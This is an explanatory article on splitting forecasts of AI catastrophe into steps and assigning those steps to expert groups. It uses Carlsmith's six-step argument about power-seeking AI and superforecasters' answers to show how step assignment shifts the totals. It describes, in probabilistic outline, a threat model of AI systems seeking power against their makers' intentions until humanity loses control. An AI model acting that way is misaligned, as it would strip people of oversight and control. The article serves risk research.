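# Assigning the Steps of an AI Risk Forecast to Different Expert Groups

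## What does it mean to give each step of a risk forecast to a different group?

A forecast of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) usually covers several events that must happen in sequence. An AI system gains a dangerous ability, somebody misuses it or the system acts against its makers' intentions, and the damage grows until it is catastrophic. A forecaster can assign a single probability to the whole sequence, or split it into smaller questions and combine the answers by a rule, usually multiplication. This splitting is called decomposition, and each smaller question is a step.

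Engineers used decomposition on nuclear reactors long before anyone applied it to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the practice to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts drew event trees, diagrams that begin with one mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branch wherever a safety system could work or fail. By assigning a probability to each branch, they could estimate the chance of an accident too rare to observe directly. Analysts of AI risk now do much the same, with varying numbers of steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, for example, has six premises.

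An expert on the speed of AI progress may know little about terrorists or epidemics. Organisers could assign each step to the group that knows most about it, or ask every group to forecast every step. These two methods can produce different forecasts from the same people.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. P(B given A) means the probability of B in those cases where A has occurred. The chain rule of probability theory uses such terms to work out the chance that a whole series of events occurs:

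P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which adapts engineering methods to AI, applies the rule to misuse. Its formula multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm occurs if it is misused. The last probability doesn't need a separate condition that the capability exists, because misuse already implies it.

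The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that by 2035 an AI system will exist that could guide untrained people through building a biological weapon. If it exists, the chance that someone uses it in an attack by that date is 20%. If there is an attack, the chance that it kills more than a million people is 10%. Multiplying these gives the forecast for the whole chain, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. In 1,000 possible futures, the system exists in 500, an attack follows in 100 of those, and 10 of the attacks kill more than a million people.

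The rule is exact even when the events influence each other, provided that each number after the first is conditional on the earlier events. A security specialist could easily overlook the condition and estimate the overall chance of such an attack by 2035. The correct answer to that question is 10%, since attacks occur in 100 of the 1,000 futures. Multiplying by 10% instead of 20% counts the doubt about the AI system twice and halves the final forecast to 0.5%. For this reason, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that analysts need a coherent scenario, with the links between events spelled out, before they can calculate conditional probabilities. But according to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also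 good at helping it evade detection.

A forecast can change a great deal depending on the conditions it assumes. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that LLMs had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

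Readers can also mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined roughly as AI that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not the 50% that "a median year of 2050" suggests.

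### What each group could know

Machine learning researchers are the obvious people to ask whether a capability will arrive, because they build and study AI systems. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), surveyed 2,778 of them and judged them well placed to make educated guesses, because they know the technology and how it has developed. They also warned that these researchers might lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's path. Staff at the leading AI companies may have a further advantage, since they can see systems before the public does.

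Security specialists and biologists know more about what happens after a dangerous system exists, including who attempts attacks, which practical obstacles stop them, and how a disease spreads. Few of them follow AI closely. At a workshop Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants said that meaningful estimates need people with both deep knowledge of a field and enough knowledge of AI, and that such people are very rare. If so, a biologist may be the best available judge of an epidemic and still struggle with a question that begins "given an AI system that can do the following".

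Economists study how technologies spread through companies and labour markets, which can take decades even when a technology is very powerful. They would be better suited to a step about mass unemployment or financial collapse than to one about pathogens. Policy researchers study governments and regulators, whose reactions could interrupt a chain of events at almost any point.

Superforecasters are generalists, and organisers choose them for their accuracy on short-run questions. Researchers first identified them by their rank at the end of a forecasting season that lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). They may be better than specialists at judging how often events of a given kind happen, or at turning a vague sense of doubt into a number. It is less clear that this skill carries over to technical questions without precedent. The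 workshop participants thought that some superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain estimates, but were unsure whether they could do so on questions such as how much a given LLM capability would help with one step of a cyberattack.

### Matched and all-steps designs

In a matched design, each step goes only to the group that the organisers judge most expert on it. In an all-steps design, every group answers every step. The table gives invented answers to the biological weapon example from three panels, which are groups of people who answer the same questions under the same procedure.

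| Panel | System exists by 2035 | Attack, given the system | Over a million deaths, given an attack | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6% |
| Security specialists | 40% | 20% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Biologists | 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.6% |

A matched design collects three of these nine answers: the machine learning researchers' 50%, the security specialists' 20% and the biologists' 10%. Their product is 1%. With all nine answers, the organisers could multiply the middle answers for each step (50%, 20% and 20%) to get 2%, or take the middle of the three groups' products, which is 1.6%. They could also still calculate the matched forecast, while the organisers of a matched study cannot recover the six answers they did not collect.

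In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used what was in effect an all-steps design. They point out that forecasting AI's economic effects means forecasting both what AI will be able to do and how that will affect the economy, and that different fields study the two parts. They still put both parts to all five of their groups: academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast growth and employment under each scenario. A matched version would have taken the scenario probabilities from the AI company employees and the growth forecasts from the economists. Because everyone answered both parts, the researchers could work out how much of the disagreement came from each.

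The argument for matching is that experts know their own fields best. The machine learning researchers' 30% in the last step may reflect little more than unfamiliarity with epidemics, yet an all-steps design that weights the panels equally counts it as much as the biologists' 10%. Matching also saves time for specialists, who have little to spare. The risk models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) often contain tens of parameters, each with estimates for about five levels of AI capability. With thirty parameters, an expert who answered everything would make about 150 estimates, and the method calls for two rounds.

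With matching, the panels may make correlated errors, meaning mistakes that tend to go in the same direction. If each panel in the example overstates its own step by half, the answers become 75%, 30% and 15%, and their product is 3.4% instead of 1%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but the panels may all err in the same direction because their members follow the same news or agreed to take part because AI already worries them. An all-steps design has the same weakness, but it does provide a second opinion on every step.

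The other worry is a framing mismatch, in which two panels read the same condition or outcome differently. Wording can matter a great deal even within one profession. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The two events look almost identical, but the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The researchers do not know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs. If one panel forecasts the arrival of such machines with tasks in mind, and another forecasts the consequences with occupations in mind, multiplying their answers may give a probability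 that does not apply to any single course of events.

### Collecting, combining and scoring answers

Many expert panels use the Delphi method, a survey in rounds. People answer separately and anonymously, a facilitator shows them the group's answers and reasons, and they may then revise their own answers. In the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi, experts investigate a question and make a first estimate, then discuss it and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second estimates. Delphi is meant to limit the influence of status and dominant personalities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They add that Delphi reduces artificial disagreement, because people who misunderstood a definition can correct themselves.

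This does not remove all the ambiguity. Their top level of harm covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different routes to that level. Separate panels add to the problem because, if each sees only its own members' answers, discussion can lead a panel to agree firmly on an interpretation that the next panel does not share.

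Organisers often summarise a panel's answers by their median, the middle answer when they are sorted by size. If five people say 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%, the median is 3%, while the mean is about 14% because of the 60% answer. Other ways of summarising are also defensible. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* instructs teams to discuss large differences and then keep the highest remaining estimate, so as not to understate a danger. If the products in the table stayed the same after such a discussion, the forecast would be 6%.

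Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Knowing a subject does not guarantee good calibration. An article in the magazine Resources covers 530 experts who answered test questions from their own fields between 2006 and 2018. For about three quarters of them, a standard statistical test would reject the hypothesis that their probabilities were accurate.

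The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists two components of the score, calibration and resolution. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that do not. If 10 of 20 events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 90% for ten of the events, of which nine happen, and 10% for the other ten, of which one happens. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, because the squared difference is 0.01 for 18 forecasts and 0.81 for the other two.

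The score is of little direct help with catastrophes. If a disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004, a tiny difference even though one forecast is twice the other. Later steps may never receive a score, because nobody can check a forecast about the misuse of a system that does not yet exist. No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI risk forecasts to matched and all-steps designs and compared the results.

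The case for matching therefore has to rest on indirect evidence about three questions: whether splitting a forecast into steps makes it more accurate regardless of who answers them, whether specialists forecast their own step better than other people do, and whether answers from different panels fit together well enough to multiply. Even if biologists beat superforecasters on every question about epidemics, the combined forecast could still be wrong if the biologists imagined a different attack from the one the security specialists had in mind.

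## How much does the answer depend on who gets which step?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of each of six steps by which people could lose control of AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, leading to an existential catastrophe by 2070. A group of superforecasters later answered the same six questions. Because both parties answered every question, we can swap their answers at individual steps and see how much the overall probability changes. The forecasts date from 2021 to 2023, so they are more useful as a worked example than as current estimates.

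### Carlsmith's six steps

The chain concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. "Advanced" means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. "Planning" means it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. "Strategically aware" means that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

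| Step, assuming all earlier steps | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecaster median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
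| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.21% |

Carlsmith's reasons draw on many subjects. Carlsmith's main doubt about step 2 was that collections of specialised systems might do the valuable work without this kind of planning. On step 3, Carlsmith expected developers to have trouble controlling what their systems aim at, but also expected testing, regulation and legal liability to discourage them from deploying doubtful ones. On step 4, Carlsmith weighed "warning shots" (smaller failures that alert people to the problem) against poor international coordination. Carlsmith gave step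 5 a fairly low probability because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from humanity losing control.

Step 3 is hard to assign because it compares a technical difficulty with how attractive a flawed system would look to the people deciding whether to use it. An AI safety researcher knows more about the technical difficulty, but an economist or a regulator may know more about the system's appeal. Organisers of a matched design would have to favour one kind of expert or split the step again.

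A single author avoids some of these problems. Carlsmith restated the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and deliberately kept the numbers consistent, so the total was again about 5%. One person can also interpret a vague term the same way at every step, whereas people who disagree about a premise may have different things in mind, as Carlsmith pointed out. The estimate was still unstable. The total ranged from about 1% to 40% with low and high guesses for the premises, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% without publishing new numbers for the steps.

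### Swapping steps with the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, paid for the superforecasters' review through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them labelled AI experts, first answered alone in September 2022. They then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. The May 2023 medians use everyone's last answers.

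The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for each of the first three steps and lower ones for each of the last three. The next table splits the chain after the third step and shows all four ways of assigning the two halves to Carlsmith or the superforecasters.

| Steps 1–3 | Steps 4–6 | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Carlsmith | 0.208 × 0.247 | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters | Superforecasters | 0.418 × 0.005 | 0.21% |
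| Superforecasters | Carlsmith | 0.418 × 0.247 | 10.3% |
| Carlsmith | Superforecasters | 0.208 × 0.005 | 0.10% |

Trading halves between the two sources widens the gap between the two totals from a factor of about 25 to about 100. The superforecasters' product for the first half of the steps is about twice Carlsmith's, but Carlsmith's product for the second half is about 49 times theirs. These differences partly cancel when each source keeps its own answers (49 ÷ 2 is about 25) and multiply when they trade halves (49 × 2 is about 100). None of the 64 ways to divide the six steps between the two sources gives a total above 10.3% or below 0.10%.

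An organiser could easily arrive at the lowest of these totals by matching each step to the group that seems best suited to it. The first three steps are mostly about AI, so they might go to the person who had studied it. The later steps depend on how governments and companies react, so they might go to generalists with a good forecasting record. That assignment gives 0.10%, which is half the product of the superforecasters' own answers and a fiftieth of Carlsmith's.

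The calculation shows how much the total depends on which group answers which step, but it contains no evidence about which answers are right. The result also depends on when the superforecasters answered. With their medians from September 2022 (67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%), the mixed totals are 7.1% and 0.64%, which differ by a factor of 11.

### Do other reviewers change the picture?

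Carlsmith is one author rather than a community of experts, and the other reviews that Open Philanthropy requested give some idea of how much this matters. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve public reviews by several philosophers and AI safety researchers, an anonymous software engineer and an anonymous computer scientist. Nine of the reviewers gave a number for every step, and their median estimates for the six steps were 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%.

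These medians multiply to 9.6%. If this group replaces Carlsmith in the swap, the mixed totals are 11.8% and 0.17%, which differ by a factor of 70. The unmixed totals differ by a factor of 46, so mixing still widens the gap, but by less than with Carlsmith's numbers. The nine are not a random sample of any profession, so this shows only that the result doesn't depend on Carlsmith's particular numbers.

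Swaps between individual reviewers usually have the opposite effect, bringing the two totals closer together. The answers of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, multiply to 44%, and those of Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, to 0.4%. Using Kokotajlo's answers for the first three steps and Garfinkel's for the last three gives 5.8%, and the reverse gives 3.0%. The gap shrinks from more than 100-fold to about twofold because Kokotajlo gave higher probabilities than Garfinkel in both halves of the chain. Swapping halves narrows the gap in 29 of the 36 possible pairs among the nine reviewers.

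Mixing thus widens the gap when one group is more worried about the early steps and the other about the late ones. This also happened among the superforecasters. In September 2022, the medians of the ten labelled as AI experts multiplied to 0.16%, and those of the other eleven to about 0.75%. Using the AI experts' medians for the first three steps and the others' for the last three gives 1.7%, and the reverse gives 0.07%. The ratio between the higher and lower estimates grows from about 5 to about 23.

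The choice of person within a field can matter more than the choice of field. On step 3, the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1% and Kokotajlo gave 75%. If Carlsmith's other five answers stay the same, the total is 0.013% with Thorstad's number and 9.6% with Kokotajlo's. The underlying dispute is unresolved. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) still argues that the case for concern needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. Using the median would reduce the influence of any one reviewer, but the estimate would still depend heavily on whom the organisers invited.

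### One group, several totals

The superforecasters also estimated the probability of the whole chain directly. In May 2023 their median was 1%, about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians for each step. The two figures can differ even if every forecaster was consistent, because the product of the group's medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products.

Suppose three people each give consistent probabilities for two steps. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. If the third person had instead given 90% for both steps, the product of the medians would be 81%, while the median of the products would still be 9%.

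The superforecasters' first round shows the effect in real data. The step medians from September 2022 multiply to 0.9%, but the median of the individual products, for the 20 people who gave usable answers to all six steps, is 0.14%. Many of them gave one very low answer, but on different steps. One gave 5% on step 1, another 5% on step 3, and a third 0.001% on step 4. One such answer is enough to make a person's product small, but it has little effect on the median for that step.

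Some individuals were also inconsistent, giving overall estimates higher than the product of their step answers. One superforecaster put the overall risk at 5% when the product was 0.007%, another said 15% when it was 0.4%, and Kokotajlo said 65% when it was 44%. They may have included catastrophes that skip one of the steps, for which Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two. They may also have failed to assume that the earlier steps had happened when estimating the later ones, which is one of the errors behind the so-called multiple-stage fallacy. In a matched design nobody answers every step, so organisers would notice such conflicts only if they also asked for an overall estimate.

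After the discussion, the two ways of summarising the group even moved in opposite directions. Between September 2022 and May 2023, the product of the superforecasters' step medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while their median direct estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. Whether they appear to have become more or less worried therefore depends on the summary used.

Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median forecasts were 40% that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, 6% that losing control of it would cause human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product for the six steps. Both figures can be right, since the AGI question allows another 130 years and does not require the same sequence of events.

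The same group gave 80% for APS systems by 2070 and only 40% for AGI, which is harder to explain. An APS system needs to beat the best humans only at some important tasks, so it could arrive first, but Carlsmith questioned whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap. If a separate panel were assigned step 1 and read "APS system" as roughly "AGI", it might answer 40% instead of 80%, which would halve the probability of the whole chain.

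One superforecaster, who was among the ten AI experts, ran into this problem even without a second panel and gave two forecasts for each question, using two definitions of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged each pair so that the double entries would not distort the group's median. The averages, 91.5% for step 1 and 0.054% for step 4, do not describe what the forecaster believed under either definition. Most surveys allow only one number per question, so a respondent who saw two meanings would have to choose one, and the organisers might never find out which.

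### Who is the expert on the last step?

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. Carlsmith did not find their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. Carlsmith had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower. But Carlsmith accepted that good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which their written arguments might not show.

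Carlsmith had another reason not to defer on step 6, which is whether humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. This is largely a question of ethics. Someone who expects the AI systems that take over to have good values or happy lives may consider it less of a disaster than someone who thinks people should choose their own future. No event could show which of them was right, so a record of accurate forecasts is little help in deciding who should answer.

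The choice of panel for this step still changes the result. In September 2022, the median answer was 20% among the superforecasters labelled AI experts and 95% among the others. Three of the reviewers who answered it were philosophers. Christian Tarsney gave 80%, Ben Levinstein 90% and Thorstad 98%. The superforecasters' product would rise from 0.21% to 0.47% if their 40% for this step were replaced with the philosophers' median of 90%. Despite answering 98% here, Thorstad had by far the lowest total of the nine reviewers, 0.00002%.

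## Does splitting a forecast into steps make it more accurate?

Matching steps to expert groups makes little sense unless people judge the steps better than they judge the whole. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning some people to answer a whole question and others to answer it in parts. The classic experiments asked about quantities that anyone could look up, so they show clearly which version did better, but those questions are very different from forecasts of catastrophe.

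### Estimating quantities

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) describes an experiment in which 151 business school students answered up to five questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students estimated the total directly. The others estimated quantities such as the population, the percentages who smoked or chewed tobacco, how much each user consumed in a day, and how many cigarettes made a pound. The researchers then combined these estimates into a total.

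Each answer's error was the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer of either 2 or 50 scores 5 when the true value is 10. Splitting the tobacco question cut the median error from 103 to 2.1 in one group of students, from 18 to 7.4 in another, and from 9 to 5.7 in the third. Across all questions and groups, splitting did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and slightly worse in one.

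Splitting a question into steps helped least with the number of American families, which students could already estimate well, and most with questions they knew little about. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent in for a chewing gum contest (66.5 million). Splitting it reduced one group's median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which was still too large for the estimate to be useful.

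MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental Decomposition* that splitting can also reduce accuracy. They randomly assigned 280 people to direct or split versions of ten problems, six of which appear here.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Average error factor, direct | Average error factor, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
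| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions. It worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller quantities, although the effect was statistically significant only for the number of Argentine immigrants. The split version of that problem included the population of the United States, so people had to work down from hundreds of millions to a few thousand, and the median person's population estimate was off by a factor of two.

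MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed an earlier experiment and found a similar pattern. For six large quantities on which people disagreed widely, splitting cut the group's typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller and more familiar quantities, such as the number of physicians, the error rose from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

They concluded that splitting should help when the whole is hard to estimate, people know the parts better than the whole, and errors in the parts do not tend to go in the same direction. In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. MacGregor and Armstrong suggested giving different parts of a problem to different experts, which is the matched design, but they did not test it.

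### Do the results carry over to probabilities?

None of the ten problems in MacGregor and Armstrong's study asked for a tiny probability, so the study doesn't show whether splitting would help with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. It might help, since that number is extreme and unfamiliar, and MacGregor and Armstrong mention tiny probabilities as another kind of extreme value, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year (one in 100 million). But a student with no idea how much tobacco the country grows still has some idea how many people live there and how many of them smoke, while hardly anyone has comparable knowledge of how often people would misuse an AI system that does not exist yet.

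The few experiments on probabilities have had conflicting results. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions either directly or by way of a related event. In the second method, they judged how likely an answer was if the event was true, how likely it was if the event was false, and how likely the event was. This method gave more accurate probabilities, and more consistent ones when the students repeated the questionnaire.

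Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, describe a less encouraging experiment from 1988. Researchers calculated the probabilities of combined events, such as two things both happening, from people's answers about the parts. The calculated probabilities necessarily obeyed the rules of probability, but they were no better calibrated than the same people's direct forecasts. People whose answers were more consistent were not better calibrated either.

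Wright and colleagues suspect that the participants thought about the problems differently from the experimenters, so the parts were no easier for them than the whole. They recommend letting people split a problem in their own way. In a small comparison by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who made their own split were somewhat less accurate than 11 who were given one, but the difference could have been due to chance. Letting people choose their own split is difficult in a matched design, since every panel has to accept the same one.

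The arithmetic may explain part of the disagreement. The business students' three answers produce a weighted average, in which errors tend to cancel. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a parliament will pass a bill after an election with two equally likely results. If the correct chances are 60% after one result and 20% after the other, the overall chance is 40%. A forecaster who says 70% and 10% still gets 40%. If the errors are unrelated and typically about 10 percentage points, the average is typically off by about 7. But if the forecaster is 10 points too high in both cases, the average is also 10 points too high, and splitting does not help. Andradòttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, model this kind of splitting to find when it gives more precise estimates than asking directly.

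A forecast split into steps multiplies the estimates for each step, so errors accumulate even if some of them offset each other. If each of six estimates is typically off by a factor of 1.2 in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. If all six are 20% too high, the product is about three times the correct value. Splitting makes a forecast more accurate only if a direct guess would be further off than the product.

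### Tests with language models

Recent tests have used language models instead of people. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to forecast 100 events, adding various short instructions to the question. The models' average Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.208 and 0.227. Asking the models to break the event down made the score worse by 0.007, and asking for a rough calculation from component guesses made it worse by 0.008. Asking them to break the question down by time improved it by 0.008. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance.

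In the main analysis of a second experiment with six models, a longer prompt written by superforecasters clearly made forecasts less accurate, worsening the Brier score by 0.023. It told the model to think of two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each were true, and then settle on a final probability. In the first experiment, an instruction to start from an initial probability and update it on specific information had worsened the score by a similar amount (0.03).

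Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, got a better result with newer models and a different method. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then read this material and the research on the main question, and gave a single probability without having to multiply the subquestion forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the subquestions. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of samples, just short of the usual 95% standard.

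All of this gain was in calibration. The model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. The subquestions also led to extra research, done two days after the rest, so the benefit may have come from having more, and more recent, information. If so, organisers could get the same benefit by having specialists brief the forecasters on each step, without multiplying anyone's answers together.

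Making forecasts more consistent with each other may also improve accuracy, despite what Wright and colleagues found in people. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a trained model revised another forecaster's probabilities to make the answers to related questions more consistent. The revisions reduced the Brier score by 9% to 10%, from 0.152 to about 0.138. The paper did not test splitting, and the training may have improved accuracy in other ways.

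### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps tends to give too low an answer. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares has made the same objection. They argue that people do not fully take the earlier steps into account when judging the later ones, avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, and forget other routes to the same outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that someone could therefore make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

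The usual example is Donald Trump's first campaign, in which he won the Republican nomination. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to survive to win it. Silver put the chance of surviving each at about 50%, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%.

Giving Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages would be correct if surviving one stage didn't make surviving the next more likely. Suppose he was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is still 50%. But nine out of ten candidates who survive it are strong, so the chance of surviving the second is 82%, and the chance at each later stage is close to 90%. His chance of surviving all six is therefore 27%, compared with 1.6% if every stage is set at 50%.

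The rule is hard to follow even for forecasters who know it, because imagining a surprising success is less convincing than watching one happen. A matched design could make the rule even harder to follow. For example, a panel of epidemic specialists might accept, for the sake of the question, that a dangerous AI system exists and that somebody has used it in an attack, without thinking about what the world would have to be like for both to happen.

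The argument about extreme probabilities also has some support. By late March 2016, prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 75%. According to Arbital, reaching that figure required something like 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention, which might have sounded overconfident to a cautious forecaster. Using 65% and 75% instead would have given an overall chance of 49%.

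*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* documents a related bias. When people divide probability among a list of events, their answers drift towards an equal share for each. If the list contained only "yes" and "no", their answers would drift towards 50%.

Avoiding extreme probabilities can make the total too high instead of too low, because moving the estimate for an unlikely step towards 50% raises it. For example, if the correct probabilities in a four-step chain are 95% for each of the first three steps and 2% for the last, the total is 1.7%. A forecaster who says 80% for each of the first three and 10% for the last gets 5.1%, about three times the correct total. Forecasts of catastrophe often include at least one very unlikely step, so avoiding extreme numbers could make them too high.

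Omitting a route always lowers the total. In the invented biological weapon example from the first section, 10 of 1,000 possible futures end in catastrophe, and in 500 of the 1,000 the capable AI system never appears. Suppose that in 4% of those 500, attackers manage with a weaker AI system. That adds 20 attacks, and if a tenth of them kill over a million people, there are two more catastrophes. The chance of an AI-assisted attack that deadly is then 1.2%. The original 1% is correct only for attacks that use the capable system.

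### Replies and opposite errors

Defenders of splitting point out that the chain rule is true, so any error must come from the numbers or the list of steps. Yudkowsky had called the blogger jefftk's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example of the fallacy. In response, jefftk's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* agreed that people can misuse the method. It is harder to establish how often careful forecasters do so. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a direct estimate five times the product of their median answers for the steps. The fallacy would produce such a gap, but there is no outcome to show which figure was closer.

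Forecasts of the whole sequence are also prone to a well-known bias, the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it as judging two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from Joe Biden's presidency. "Kamala Harris will become president" is at least as likely as "Biden will be removed from office and Harris will become president", because the first statement is true whenever the second is. The longer version can still seem more plausible because it includes how Harris would become president.

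A detailed story about AI could mislead people in the same way. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance that an epidemic will kill a million people by 2035, but a 3% chance that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that does so. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. If the same person instead gives a 10% chance of such an attack and a 10% chance that it would kill that many people, multiplying the two gives 1%, which is consistent with the 2% forecast. The product can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step, but it will still be too high if the story has made every step seem too likely.

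Splitting a forecast can also count the same evidence twice. The method in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) starts with a base probability and multiplies the odds by a number for each relevant factor, assuming that the factors are independent given the outcome. With a base probability of 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. Two factors that each double the odds bring them to 1 to 1, or 50%. If both factors reflect the same news, the odds should double only once, giving 33%. The decomposition prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) likewise asks for independent or "semi-independent" parts, and its example of a company facing bankruptcy includes both revenue and market conditions, which usually rise and fall together.

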